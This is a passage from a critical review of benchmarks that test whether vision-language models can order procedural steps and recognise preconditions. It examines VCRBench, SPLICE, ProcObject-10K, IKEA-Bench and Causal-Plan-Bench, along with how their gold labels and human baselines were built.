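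In the cutlet recipe, heating the oil and beating the egg are adjacent steps that don't depend on each other, so they would form one clip. Frying the cutlets and chopping the parsley would form another. That leaves four clips: oil and egg; coating; frying and parsley; garnishing. Each clip after the first depends on the one before it, so only one of the 24 possible orders works, and a person who knows the dependencies can score 100%. The same is true of any recipe if a new clip starts whenever a step depends on something in the current clip.

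Grouping therefore solves the scoring problem, but it puts independent steps inside the same clip, so VCRBench can't test whether a model recognizes that the oil and the egg can go in either order. It also doesn't penalize a model that treats every usual order as required.

The method also relies on the curators to spot the independent steps. If they miss a pair, the gold label is again just the order in one video. The paper doesn't report how many people did the grouping or how often they agreed. Eight student volunteers ordered the clips from about 40% of the videos and got 96.4% right, which is some reassurance, because that would be hard if many videos still had several equally plausible orders. But the volunteers could also have chosen between two valid answers by using the usual order of the steps or traces of earlier steps in the picture.

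### Scores below chance

On VCRBench, 15 of the 18 open models scored below the 7.8% expected from random guessing. This is possible because Sarkar and Etemad never left the clips in their original order, so the answer "Clip 1, Clip 2, Clip 3" is always wrong. Several models answered this way, and one counted up to 30.

A model that always listed the clips in numerical order would get no sequences right and, given the mix of video lengths, about 20% of the positions. LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B got 0.0% of sequences and 17.4% of positions right. Scores like these suggest that a model fell back on a default answer, so they are very weak evidence of what it knows about the activities in the videos.

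### Recognising the clips and ordering them

Sarkar and Etemad tested whether the models could recognise what was happening in a single clip by asking them to choose among three descriptions, two of which came from other steps of the same procedure. Most models chose correctly about 80% of the time. The researchers concluded that models recognise individual events but fail to connect them.

However, 80% is not high enough to support this conclusion, because a model usually has to recognise every clip to get the sequence right. If it recognises each clip with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it will recognise all of them in about 40% of VCRBench's videos. Some of the 80% must also be lucky guesses. A model that knows 70% of the clips and guesses on the rest would score 80% on the quiz, but it would know all the clips in only about 24% of the videos. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored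 29.0% on the full task, which is within this range, so missed clips alone could account for its score. (A model can sometimes place an unfamiliar clip by elimination, so these figures aren't strict limits.)

Poor recognition can't explain every failure, though. The 72B version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video did better than Qwen on the recognition quiz but ordered only 5.2% of the sequences correctly.

A second experiment is more informative. Sarkar and Etemad had models describe the clips first and then, in a separate prompt, order the descriptions. They tried several variants with Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

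| Method | Sequences correct |
|---|---|
| Order the clips directly | 29.0% |
| Describe all clips at once, then order the descriptions | 49.9% |
| The same, with the video included in the ordering prompt | 46.6% |
| Describe one clip at a time, then order the descriptions | 54.2% |
| Describe one clip at a time, then compare descriptions two at a time | 51.0% |

The best method added 25.2 points without new training or outside information. Qwen must therefore have already had enough visual ability and procedural knowledge to order about half the videos, but it didn't manage to apply both in a single step. On the longest videos, which have seven clips, its correct answers rose from 1 to 8 out of 24.

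Much of the gain from using two prompts may come from making the model write down the activity in each clip before ordering the clips. The original prompt also told models to identify the activities first, but in the example the paper prints, Qwen gave only the final order. The paper doesn't test a single prompt that requires a description of each clip and then an order, so it's unclear whether splitting the task adds anything further.

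Describing the clips one at a time instead of together raised the score by 4.3 points, although the ordering prompt stayed the same. This suggests that poor descriptions were still causing some of the errors. The experiment can't show how many of the remaining errors come from ordering, because the researchers never gave the model correct descriptions, such as CrossTask's own step labels.

They do infer that models rely mainly on their knowledge of language for this kind of task, and that vision may even hurt performance, because adding the video to the ordering prompt lowered the score from 49.9% to 46.6%. The difference is 12 videos out of 365, which could easily be chance.

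### How SPLICE filters videos

Ballout and colleagues kept COIN's original segments as clips and tried to remove the videos whose order nobody could work out. They started with 3,600 videos of up to seven clips each. Four of the authors put the clips in order without seeing the original sequence. Two people worked on each video, one with short captions and one without.

The annotators could mark a video as inconclusive if it repeated the same demonstration, split a continuous action such as chest compressions over several clips, or showed unrelated actions, such as cutting different vegetables, with nothing to indicate which came first. The team dropped only the 219 videos (6%) that both of its annotators marked.

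Unlike grouping, this leaves many independent steps in the benchmark. A video in which someone chops parsley at an arbitrary moment stays in if only one of the two annotators is willing to put its clips in order. The removed videos include the clearest examples of independent steps, such as the vegetables.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what SPLICE is meant to measure. VCRBench requires the order that completes the task. SPLICE's prompt explains that someone has split and shuffled a video and requests the correct temporal sequence, so the original order is the right answer by definition, even if the steps are independent. In the paper's karate example, the opening and closing salutes look identical except for cues such as sweat and breathing. Telling them apart is a fair test of observation, but it doesn't involve preconditions.

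The same four authors filtered the videos and produced the human score, and removing videos that they found impossible must have raised it. But even if they had got all 219 removed videos wrong, they would have scored 79.7% on the full set instead of 84.9%. That difference hardly affects the comparison with Gemini, which scored 51.1%, but it would matter for a model that scored 80%. The four are also cognitive scientists who had each ordered 1,800 sets of clips, so they are not typical viewers, and no outside group repeated the task.

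Human accuracy also drops steeply as the number of clips grows, which the overall score doesn't show. People correctly ordered only 55% of the 172 six-clip videos and 41% of the 96 seven-clip videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved five of the 77 six-clip videos that people misordered and three of the 57 seven-clip ones. Ballout and colleagues see this as further evidence of the gap in visual reasoning. But if the clips don't reveal which of several valid orders the person in the video followed, people and models should both fail on the same videos. The team could check this with data it already has. If the two annotators independently gave the same "wrong" order, that order is probably sensible.

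In SPLICE, 1,020 of the videos have only two clips, so random guessing puts half of them in the right order. As a result, random guessing scores 21.1% on SPLICE, almost three times its score on VCRBench, and scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

### What captions add

Ballout and colleagues also gave the models COIN's step labels as captions, with and without the video. The table gives the share of sequences that were exactly right.

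| | Video only | Captions only | Video and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.9% | not run | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.1% | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.0% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 29.9% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.9% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 29.0% | 47.7% | 48.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 22.6% | 42.1% | 42.6% |

Captions helped every model but not people. The researchers suggest that models rely less on visual understanding than on language priors, which here would be knowledge from text about how a task usually goes. A simpler explanation is that the captions named steps that the models had failed to recognise but people had already recognised.

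The two Qwen models are the best evidence for the simpler explanation. They have the same vision encoder but language models of very different sizes. With captions alone, the larger model did far better (54.0% against 33.2%), so it must be better at ordering steps that are described in text. With video alone, the two were level. The larger model's extra knowledge apparently didn't help there because it couldn't recognize what the clips showed, or couldn't keep several clips apart.

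Adding the video to the captions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by almost 17 points, so not all models neglect the video when they have text. For InternVL2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and the larger Qwen, the video added no more than about three points. They may have ignored it in favour of the text, but LLaVA-OneVision scored barely above chance on video alone, so it may have been unable to get much information from the video in the first place.

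Knowledge from text must still play some part, because ordering captions without a video requires it. The experiment can't show whether a model would rely on that knowledge when the video contradicts it. Testing this would require videos in which someone visibly departs from the usual order, for example by chopping the parsley first. A model that put the parsley clip near the end, despite chopped parsley in the background of every other clip, would be following a language prior. COIN should have plenty of suitable videos, since about a fifth of its steps don't follow the reference order.

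Even with captions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 14 points below people. Its remaining errors could come from trouble ordering the clips. They could also come from missed visual details, because the captions average fewer than five words and leave out most of what is visible.

### Making and replacing

Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly ordered the clips in 68.4% of the SPLICE videos about making something, but only 32.1% of those about changing or replacing something. People scored about the same on both groups (86.0% and 85.0%), and videos in the two groups had similar numbers of clips. Ballout and colleagues classify making as mostly causal and temporal reasoning and replacing as mostly contextual reasoning, and conclude that models are better at causal and temporal reasoning.

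The classification doesn't fit the way these benchmarks define dependency. Nobody can remove a printer's toner cartridge until the door is open, which is as strict a precondition as any in cooking. The videos probably differ more in appearance than in dependency. Food changes visibly during cooking, so a model can sort the clips by how finished the dish looks, but a printer looks much the same before and after someone replaces the cartridge.

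The SPLICE paper's own analysis also suggests that Gemini tended to put similar-looking clips together. In videos about replacing parts of electrical appliances, with four or more clips, Gemini put the first and last clips next to each other 57.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for people. The paper gives the chance rate as 27.3%, but this is too low. Two particular clips are neighbours in 2/n of all orders of n clips, which is 50% for four clips and 29% for seven. With SPLICE's overall mix of lengths, the rate would be about 44%. The tendency is probably real, but weaker than the paper suggests.

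Similarly, on VCRBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ordered 52.9% of the French toast videos correctly but only 12.0% of the videos about changing a tyre, even though the two sets have similar numbers of clips (five to seven and four to seven, respectively). Loosening a wheel nut and tightening it look very similar in a short clip.

### Models as judges of picture sequences

Spotting a wrong order should be easier than producing the right one. Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Order Matters* by using models as judges. Each model received the written steps of a recipe and two sets of pictures, one correct and one altered, and chose the set that fitted the recipe better. The researchers made 600 such pairs from 100 cooking sequences. They replaced pictures with ones from other recipes in half the pairs and changed the order in the other half.

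With the best prompt layout, LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, picked the correct one of two picture sets 72% of the time when the other set contained pictures that didn't belong. When the other set was in the wrong order, it picked correctly only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. A version of the model trained on similar comparisons reached 62% on order.

The researchers also swapped neighbouring pictures at different points in the sequence:

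| Pictures swapped | LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 45% | 92% | 54% |
| Second and third | 49% | 77% | 52% |
| Third and fourth | 49% | 69% | 54% |
| Fourth and fifth | 50% | 72% | 49% |
| Fifth and sixth | 54% | 58% | 47% |

LLaVA-OneVision did slightly better on late swaps, while Gemma did much worse on them. Ianaro and colleagues describe Gemma's pattern as "unchanged, and steeper" compared with the small models, but it runs in the opposite direction. They attribute these position effects to the way transformers, the architecture behind these models, handle the position of each token, and that explanation would have to account for both patterns.

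Gemma's decline over the first three swaps is probably real, since each figure is based on at least 90 recipes. The last row is much less certain because only 20 recipes had six pictures. Position may not be the cause of the decline, because later pictures also show later stages of cooking, which may be harder to tell apart. The researchers could separate the effects of position and cooking stage by removing the first few steps from a recipe, which would move the same pair of pictures to the start.

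As in the cutlet recipe, some neighbouring steps can be swapped and the order still works. The gold label is still fair because the judge is also given the written steps and can compare the pictures with them. But this makes the task mainly a test of matching pictures to a list, much like ISO-Bench if its appendix is right.

Missing answers are a problem here too. Gemma scored 91% in the main comparison, but this excludes the 38.6% of cases in which it gave no usable answer. Counting these as wrong would lower its score to 56%. Qwen3.6's score ranged from 49% to 83% depending only on how the prompt arranged the text and pictures.

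In a small additional test, the models had to put four historical pictures in chronological order. LLaVA-Critic, another 7B model, answered D, C, B, A for eight of the ten sets, whatever the pictures showed. This is the same kind of default answer as counting upwards on VCRBench.

### Newer models on related tasks

A benchmark of multi-panel Chinese memes, also called *Order Matters* (2026), tests more recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the logical order of shuffled panels in 75.2% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 57.8%. Gemini scored over 90% when the panels were already in the correct order, so the order in which a model sees the panels still affects its answer. VCRBench never presents the clips in the correct order, so models can't benefit from this effect.

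The most recent results, from November 2026, are in *EvOrderBench* by Feng, Li and colleagues. Models saw four or six frames from a video and were asked which of two actions came first. They could also answer "unclear". In one example, the first frames show a lamp that is off and a closed notebook, and the last frames show the lamp on and the notebook open. Without a frame from in between, nobody can know which changed first. The benchmark has 579 such questions, each with several sets of frames, only some of which show the order.

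| Model | Correct when the frames settle the order | Correct "unclear" when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, without reasoning | 88.6% | 32.9% |

Ordering two actions is much easier than ordering seven clips, so these scores don't predict how the same models would do on SPLICE. Given these scores, though, the 2025 results probably no longer describe the best models.

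EvOrderBench also avoids the confusion over language priors, so a high score has to come from the frames. Most people have no usual order for turning on a lamp and opening a notebook, and when Feng and colleagues tested open models without any frames, the models named the true order only about half the time.

Keeping the unclear cases and giving credit for "unclear" can reveal guessing that SPLICE's approach of removing them can miss. Qwen3-VL-32B looks strong if every question has a definite answer, but it usually named an order even when the frames didn't settle it. For 13 open model set-ups, Feng and colleagues looked at the unsupported answers that stayed the same when the two actions swapped labels, and found that 58% to 84% of them were correct. The frames evidently contained hints that favoured the true order without proving it, and a benchmark like SPLICE would count these guesses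 as successes.

Steps can be independent without their order being "unclear", however. If the frames clearly show a cook frying the cutlets and then chopping the parsley, the correct answer in EvOrderBench would be that frying came first, although the recipe works just as well the other way round.

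## ProcObject-10K and ProcedureVQA: preconditions, object states and next steps

To judge whether one step depends on another, a model has to recognise both steps and know what the earlier one changes and what the later one needs. A wrong yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of these the model failed at. Several newer benchmarks test the parts separately. ProcObject-10K has open-ended questions about how an object was prepared and how it changed. In ProcedureVQA, the model sees a picture of a half-finished task and has to give the next step.

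A language model wrote the answers in ProcObject-10K, and the answers in ProcedureVQA come from the order of steps in how-to articles. Neither source is enough to establish whether steps must be done in a particular order.

### Questions about a single object

Guo and Kong (2026), in *Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos*, introduced ProcObject-10K, which has 10,522 questions about clips from 1,799 videos. The videos come from COIN and from three collections filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, some of whom make mistakes. Cooking and assembly account for 87% of the questions. There are five types:

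| Type | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Precondition | How is the object prepared before this action? |
| State evolution | How does the object change between action A and action B? |
| Counterfactual | What would happen if nobody performed this action on the object? |
| Mistake | What goes wrong with the object, and why is it a mistake? |
| Readiness | Is the object ready for the last action, and what visible signs show this? |

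The model answers in its own words and also gives the times in the clip that support its answer.

In one item, someone makes tuna wraps, and the question is how the tuna mixture changes from the mixing to the end of the clip. The expected answer is that the loose mixture is salted, becomes cohesive, is spread on lettuce leaves and is rolled into wraps. A model has to follow one object through several steps, but it doesn't have to know that the cook could just as well add the salt after spreading the mixture.

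The precondition questions have the same limitation. The prompt that produced them requires an answer to include at least two things someone did to the object earlier in the clip, and it excludes anything done to other objects. For the chicken parmesan video, an answer about the chicken before frying would list the pounding, seasoning and breading, whether or not frying needs them. It would leave out the hot oil, which frying does need. The prompt's internal name for these items, "Preparation-QA", describes them better than "precondition" does.

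Counterfactual questions come closest to testing dependency, because a step depends on an earlier one if skipping the earlier one spoils it. But the prompt calls for a description of what goes wrong when someone omits a necessary action, so every expected answer describes a failure. No question has the answer "nothing much would change", which would indicate that the steps are independent, so a model that predicts failure for every skipped step would not be penalized.

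### How the questions were written and checked

Guo and Kong took runs of two to five consecutive actions from each video. Qwen3.5, an open vision-language model, first described each clip second by second, using the existing action labels as a guide. For most question types, it then received the labels, its descriptions and a few frames, and wrote the question, the answer and the supporting times. This gave 15,090 candidates.

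The first check removed questions that were too easy to answer without the video. A text-only model answered each question, and the researchers dropped about 4,500 for which its answer scored at least 4 out of 5. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the marked part of the clip supported the answer. Finally, two computer science students reviewed each item, checking that the object was visible or implied, the answer fitted the video, the marked times supported it and the wording was clear. The team corrected items that failed and removed those it couldn't repair.

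About 10,590 items remained after the first check and 10,522 made it into the benchmark, so very few can have been impossible to correct. The paper doesn't report how many answers the team corrected, which would have been a useful estimate of how often Qwen3.5 was wrong.

The students' four criteria don't cover whether a step was necessary. The video can't confirm the answer to a counterfactual question, because it normally shows someone performing the action. The students could check that the object was there and that the later steps were described correctly, but they had to judge from their own experience whether the predicted failure would happen.

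### Answering without the video

The test set has 1,050 questions, 210 of each type. Three language models scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the stored answer, without watching the video. The table shows the average scores for some of the models tested.

| Model | Question only | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.34 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.14 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | not run | 3.09 |
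| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not run | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | not run | 2.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on ProcObject-10K | not run | 3.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.48 | no video input |

Giving Claude and GPT-5.4 mini the video raised their scores by only about 0.3 points. Without it, both scored higher than seven of the nine models that were given the video and had no special training. On questions whose evidence is a short moment in the clip, mostly those about mistakes and readiness, GPT-5.4 mini scored 3.15 without the video and 3.16 with it.

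These results suggest that much of the content of the stored answers can be predicted from how such tasks usually go. The scoring is also lenient. A 3 means roughly "mostly correct", and even Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, averaged 2.48 without any visual input. The first check didn't prevent this because it removed only questions that a text-only model answered almost perfectly.

Guo and Kong also cite the models' scores for identifying supporting times as evidence that they rely on language knowledge. Each score is the overlap between the model's times and the correct times, divided by the total time that either covers. The best model without special training averaged 42.0%, and the trained one 44.5%. But the correct times cover 55% of a clip on average, so a model that always marked the whole clip would score about 55% on the full collection. It would probably score around 50% on the test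 set, which has a larger share of questions with short evidence. The models are evidently bad at marking evidence in the way the benchmark expects, but this is weak evidence of how they found their answers. The scores without video support Guo and Kong's conclusion much better.

Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B from 2.79 to 3.51, above GPT-5.4 mini. Some of that gain may come from learning Qwen3.5's phrasing and level of detail, since Qwen3.5 drafted both the training and the test answers. The paper doesn't include a human score, which would help because a person who describes the clip accurately but picks out different details might also fall well short of 5.

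### ProcedureVQA: a picture and three lists of steps

ProcedureVQA, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026 with their *Chain-of-Procedure* method, uses pictures and instructions from wikiHow. The model receives one picture and three written procedures, two of which come from other articles with similar-looking pictures. It has to find the right procedure, identify the step shown in the picture and give the next step. The 2,844 test items cover vehicles, computers, crafts, sports and working life.

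Of the six models tested, all now outdated, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy (62.5%) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the lowest (25.1%). Asking the models to reason before answering raised accuracy for three of them and lowered it for the other three, including GPT-4o, which fell to 51.8%.

The correct answer is whatever step the article lists next, even where the order hardly matters. In one printed example, about choosing ski equipment, the next step is to get a pair of poles, though nobody has to buy the rest of the equipment first. In another, which seems to be about accepting an apology, the next step is to avoid brushing off the other person's guilt. Chen and colleagues suggest that order matters less in the sports and working-life procedures, which together make up 41% of the test items.

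The model can still answer such questions fairly, because the prompt gives the procedures in their original order. Once the model has matched the picture to a line, the answer is the next line. The model can therefore solve the main task without knowing what any step requires, and the same is true of ISO-Bench if its appendix is right.

Chen and colleagues' own method works this way. It first selects the procedure, then splits any combined steps, then matches the picture to a step. The printed prompt for the last stage, which they call next-step prediction, only requests the step that the picture shows. With GPT-4o, language models acting as judges rated the predicted next steps as follows:

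| Method | Judges' score |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.2 |
| Select the procedure first | 62.6 |
| Select the procedure, then find the current step | 66.8 |
| The same, with combined steps split up | 67.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from finding the right procedure and the right line in it.

### Five sub-tasks

To find out where models fail, Chen and colleagues also split the task into five smaller ones:

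| Sub-task | The model receives | It must answer | Order knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled procedure verification | Written steps only | Whether someone shuffled them | Yes |
| Current step identification | A picture and the steps in order | Which step the picture shows | No |
| Next-step prediction | A picture and the steps in order | Which step follows | No |
| Disordered procedure adaptation | A picture and shuffled steps | Which step followed in the original | Yes |
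| Cross-procedure matching | A picture and one procedure | Whether they belong together | No |

Models did best on the two yes-or-no tasks, detecting whether a procedure had been shuffled (78.9% on average) and matching a picture to a procedure (75.6%). Guessing would score about 50% on these tasks if the answers are balanced. Scores were lower on next-step prediction and on shuffled procedures, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models align pictures with text better than they reason about causes.

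The size of the drop from recognising the current step to predicting the next one is unclear, because the paper gives it as 3% in one place and 23.9% in another. The reported average for detecting shuffles is also puzzling. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 67.2%, which the paper describes as better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the other four models, including the 7B version of Qwen, would have to average about 85% to produce it.

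Even the larger drop wouldn't show that models are bad at causal reasoning, because predicting the next step only requires reading one more line. The way the items are built may explain some of the drop. Chen and colleagues merged neighbouring steps with a probability of 50%, to imitate instructions that are less detailed than the pictures. In the cutlet recipe, heating the oil and beating the egg could become a single step. If the picture shows the oil heating, the next step counted as correct is then coating the cutlets, although the cook may not have beaten the egg yet. A model that answers "beat the egg" gets no credit, even though that answer fits the situation.

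Only the task with a picture and shuffled steps tests both vision and knowledge of order, and its gold labels are also the weakest. If the cutlet steps are shuffled and the picture shows the oil heating, the expected answer is beating the egg, but chopping the parsley would be just as good. Detecting a shuffle has a similar problem, because 14 of the 719 ways to rearrange the six cutlet steps give a workable recipe, and every rearrangement of a list of independent tips works. A model can still do well on such lists by using misplaced words like "finally" as clues, which depends more on language skill than on knowledge of procedures.

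### Furniture manuals: diagrams and video

IKEA-Bench, an assembly benchmark from April 2026, separates recognition from order more cleanly. Liu, Zhang and Xiao built it from the wordless manuals of 29 IKEA products and videos of people assembling them (*Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, 2026). It has 1,623 questions in six tasks, and the wrong options all come from the same product as the correct one. The table compares the average of 17 open models with Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested.

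| Task | Chance | Open models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a video to one of four diagrams | 25% | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Decide whether a video matches a diagram | 50% | 54.6% | 68.6% |
| Find the current step among all the diagrams | 25% | 39.2% | 65.6% |
| Choose the diagram of the next step | 25% | 33.5% | 43.1% |
| Decide whether two videos show the same step | 50% | 52.5% | 71.1% |
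| Put three diagrams in order | 25% | 45.4% | 81.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 22 points lower on choosing the next step than on recognising the current one. To choose the next step, the model has to work out which of four diagrams continues from the state in the video, whereas in ProcedureVQA it can read the answer off an ordered list.

Poor recognition and poor ordering could each cause this drop. Gemini identifies the current diagram 65.3% of the time and orders diagrams correctly 81.5% of the time. If the two skills were independent, it would do both in about 53% of cases. Its actual score is 43.1%, so combining them may be a further difficulty. The comparison is rough because the questions differ between tasks and only 65 of them test ordering.

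Liu and colleagues then replaced the diagrams with descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.6. They checked the descriptions against the dataset's lists of parts and connections and removed phrases that gave away the order, such as references to an earlier step. With descriptions, the open models' average score rose by 23.6 points for ordering, but fell by 5.1 points for matching a video to a step and by 1.7 points for choosing the next step.

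So the models had more information about assembly order than they could get from the drawings, but it didn't help them predict the next step. This is most likely because they failed to recognize what was happening in the video. When deciding whether two videos showed the same step, 11 of the 17 open models scored below the 53% they would have earned by always answering "same". Results on the shuffled-clip benchmarks also suggest that recognition is a bottleneck, but IKEA-Bench tests this more directly because it keeps the video the same and changes only the form of the instructions.

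The correct next step is still the one in the manual, even though someone may be able to fit the left and right legs in either order. Liu and colleagues don't separate such cases from steps that must come first. This is less of a problem for the ordering task, because the diagrams show how much of the furniture is already assembled. A model can use that to work out the manual's order, even where another order would also work.

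### Is a reordered caption wrong?

InstrAct-Logic uses captions to test action order. In *InstrAction*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 clips from narrated cooking videos and had a language model rearrange the actions in each caption. For example, "crack the egg and then whisk it" becomes "whisk it and then crack the egg". The tested model must choose the true caption over two or three rearranged ones, so random guessing scores between 25% and 33%.

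Existing models scored between 5.1% and 33.6%, so none was clearly better than guessing. These models rate how well a text fits a video rather than writing answers. The lowest score probably comes from a model that largely ignores word order. Such a model would give all the captions nearly the same rating and could lose most of the ties. Yang and colleagues reached 40.0% with a model trained on captions with altered verbs, and up to 44.7% when training also included rearranged captions like those in the test.

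A rearranged caption can misdescribe a clip and still give a valid procedure. If the cook chops the parsley and then heats the oil, a caption with the reverse order misreports the clip, but anyone who followed it would get the same dish. Some rearranged captions are still accurate descriptions. "Add salt and pepper" doesn't specify an order, so "add pepper and salt" is equally true. The paper describes no check for such cases. The original captions also come from speech, and narrators sometimes mention actions in a different order from the one on screen.

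Yang and colleagues present the task as a test of procedural dependencies, but a model needs the video least for the items with real dependencies. An egg has to be cracked before it can be whisked, and the "it" in "whisk it" has nothing to refer to if that step comes first, so a language model could reject a caption with that order without watching the video. When the steps are independent, a model needs the video to tell which came first. A text-only baseline would help separate these two kinds of item, but the paper doesn't include one.

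### A stricter test of preconditions

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, define preconditions as conditions that must hold before an action starts. They distinguish spatial conditions, such as a mug being within reach of the tap, from functional ones, such as a lid being able to open. Their benchmark, Causal-Plan-Bench, has 1,200 items in 12 tasks. Some of the wrong options are states that only the action would bring about.

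One question is about a cook who fills a mug at the sink and carries it to a frying pan. In the correct option, the mug is next to the sink, where it can go under the tap. In one wrong option, the mug already contains liquid, which is an effect of filling it. In another, it is still at the far end of the counter. ProcObject-10K's precondition questions cover whatever happened to the object beforehand, so they don't distinguish the state an action requires from earlier states.

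Three of the tasks are about preconditions, with 300 four-choice questions in total. Guessing would earn 25%.

| | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from the project | 87% | not run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 24% |

Across all 12 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 out of 100 and the experts scored 87. The experts helped develop the tasks, so an ordinary viewer might score lower.

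Without video, the models did no better than guessing on the precondition questions, which is very different from their results on ProcObject-10K. The wrong options all describe plausible kitchens, so knowing how cooking usually goes isn't enough to identify the right answer. ProcObject-10K, by contrast, has an open format and lenient scoring, so a model can earn points for a generally plausible account.

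The gold answers don't fully follow the strict definition, though. The correct option for the mug also places a frying pan with ground meat on the left burner. Filling a mug doesn't require a pan, and carrying water to a pan doesn't require it to be on that burner. The option mixes preconditions with incidental details, and a model can choose it by recognising which option describes the moment before the action. In another task, models explain how one step makes the next possible, such as how removing a lid lets a sponge reach the inside of a container. That question again assumes that the dependency exists.

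### What machine-written answers are worth

Machine-written questions make large collections possible. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two million candidates for Causal Plan, and Lu and colleagues estimate that generating, filtering and auditing the data cost about $70,000, or 3.5 cents per candidate. Human labels can be about as cheap. At the wages Roccabruna and colleagues paid, the graphs for MATEO's 60 test recipes cost about £96 and gave 2,566 labelled pairs, at less than 4 pence each. The bigger advantage of using a language model is that researchers don't have to recruit annotators. A model can also write explanations, which a graph doesn't contain.

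The answers in ProcObject-10K are harder to trust. If a cook draws an arrow from coating to frying, a person has at least judged that frying needs the coating. In ProcObject-10K, that judgement comes from Qwen3.5, and the reviewers saw its answer before forming their own. ISO-Bench's accept-or-reject procedure has the same weakness, but here a fluent explanation accompanies the proposed answer and may make it more convincing.

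The review for Causal Plan was stricter. Two other models filtered the candidates, and then two experts examined 200 for each task, of which 100 entered the benchmark. The experts made the same decision 96% of the time, but they were deciding whether to admit a finished item, so this doesn't show that they would have named the same preconditions themselves. Their later answers to the precondition questions are a better check, and about one in eight of those differed from the gold label. Some of these differences may be slips by the experts and others may be bad labels, so it would be worth having a second person answer those questions.

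GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the precondition questions with access to a structured record of the whole video, but it chose the gold answer only 40% of the time when it had just the clip and the options. The experts scored 87%, which suggests that the clips usually contain enough information, so the model's low score doesn't discredit the labels. But the labels' reliability has to come from the fuller record and the human review, because the model is unreliable when it answers from the clip alone.

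A similar check on ProcObject-10K would take little work. A few people could watch 100 of the counterfactual clips and, before seeing Qwen3.5's answer, write down what would happen if someone skipped the action. They should also be able to answer that nothing would go wrong.

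## Human-annotated dependency graphs: agreement and error

People who carefully annotate the same task often draw different dependency graphs. When a benchmark derives its labels from such a graph, one wrong arrow can make many labels wrong. In the six-step cutlet recipe, one missing or extra arrow can change the labels of four of the 15 pairs of steps.

*Towards Flow Graph Prediction of Open-Domain Procedural Texts* (Shirai, Kameko and Mori, 2023) annotated 120 wikiHow articles with the kind of graph that CaT-Bench uses. For *Learning Action Conditions from Instructional Manuals for Instruction Understanding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers linked actions to their preconditions and effects in 650 articles from wikiHow and Instructables, another how-to site. *ProMQA-Assembly* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2025) has graphs for 81 take-apart toys. Seminara and colleagues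 made 13 graphs for EgoProceL, a collection of first-person videos of people doing tasks. *Ego-Exo4D* has graphs for six procedures, including replacing a bicycle tube and giving CPR.

| Graphs | Who made them | What the arrows connect | Agreement on arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| wikiHow flow graphs | One annotator; another redid 10% | Words | F1 of 57.4% |
| Action conditions | At least two crowdworkers per article | Phrases the workers selected | Kappa of 0.57 (wikiHow) and 0.58 (Instructables) |
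| ProMQA-Assembly | Two annotators and an adjudicator | Steps from a fixed list | F1 of 0.74 |
| EgoProceL | Ten annotators, by majority vote | Steps from a fixed list | None given |
| Ego-Exo4D | Researchers correcting a computer-made draft | Steps from a fixed list | None given |

### What the agreement figures count

The wikiHow annotators first marked the important words in each article and then connected them with arrows. Their agreement was 90.17% on the words but only 57.43% on the arrows. An arrow can match only if both annotators marked the words at both ends. If they agreed on each word about 90% of the time, both ends would match for roughly 81% of the arrows, and agreement on the arrows between shared words would be about 57/81, or 71%. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) keeps word disagreements out of its arrow score by comparing only the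 arrows between items that both annotators marked.

Many of these arrows also don't affect the order of steps. The articles average about 31 arrows for seven steps, and an arrow such as the one from "oil" to "heat" only connects words within a single step. So the 57% doesn't mean that 43% of the labels in a benchmark like CaT-Bench would be wrong. The figure also comes from only 12 articles.

Wu and colleagues' kappa of 0.57 measures something different from the previous result, although the two look alike. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, so its value depends on how many of the links that neither person drew are included in the calculation, which the paper doesn't specify. A program also helped the crowdworkers by highlighting likely phrases in advance.

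A second experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. The researchers gave new workers the selected phrases and asked them only for the links. Measured against the final labels, their F1 was about 0.83 for preconditions on both sites, and 0.79 and 0.76 for effects. A model that scored 0.90 would predict the labels better than these workers did, but this wouldn't show that it understood the instructions better.

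The workers' confidence was a poor indicator of how much they agreed. They were "somewhat" or "not at all" confident in 17% of their wikiHow annotations and 37% of their Instructables annotations, but agreement on links was almost the same for both.

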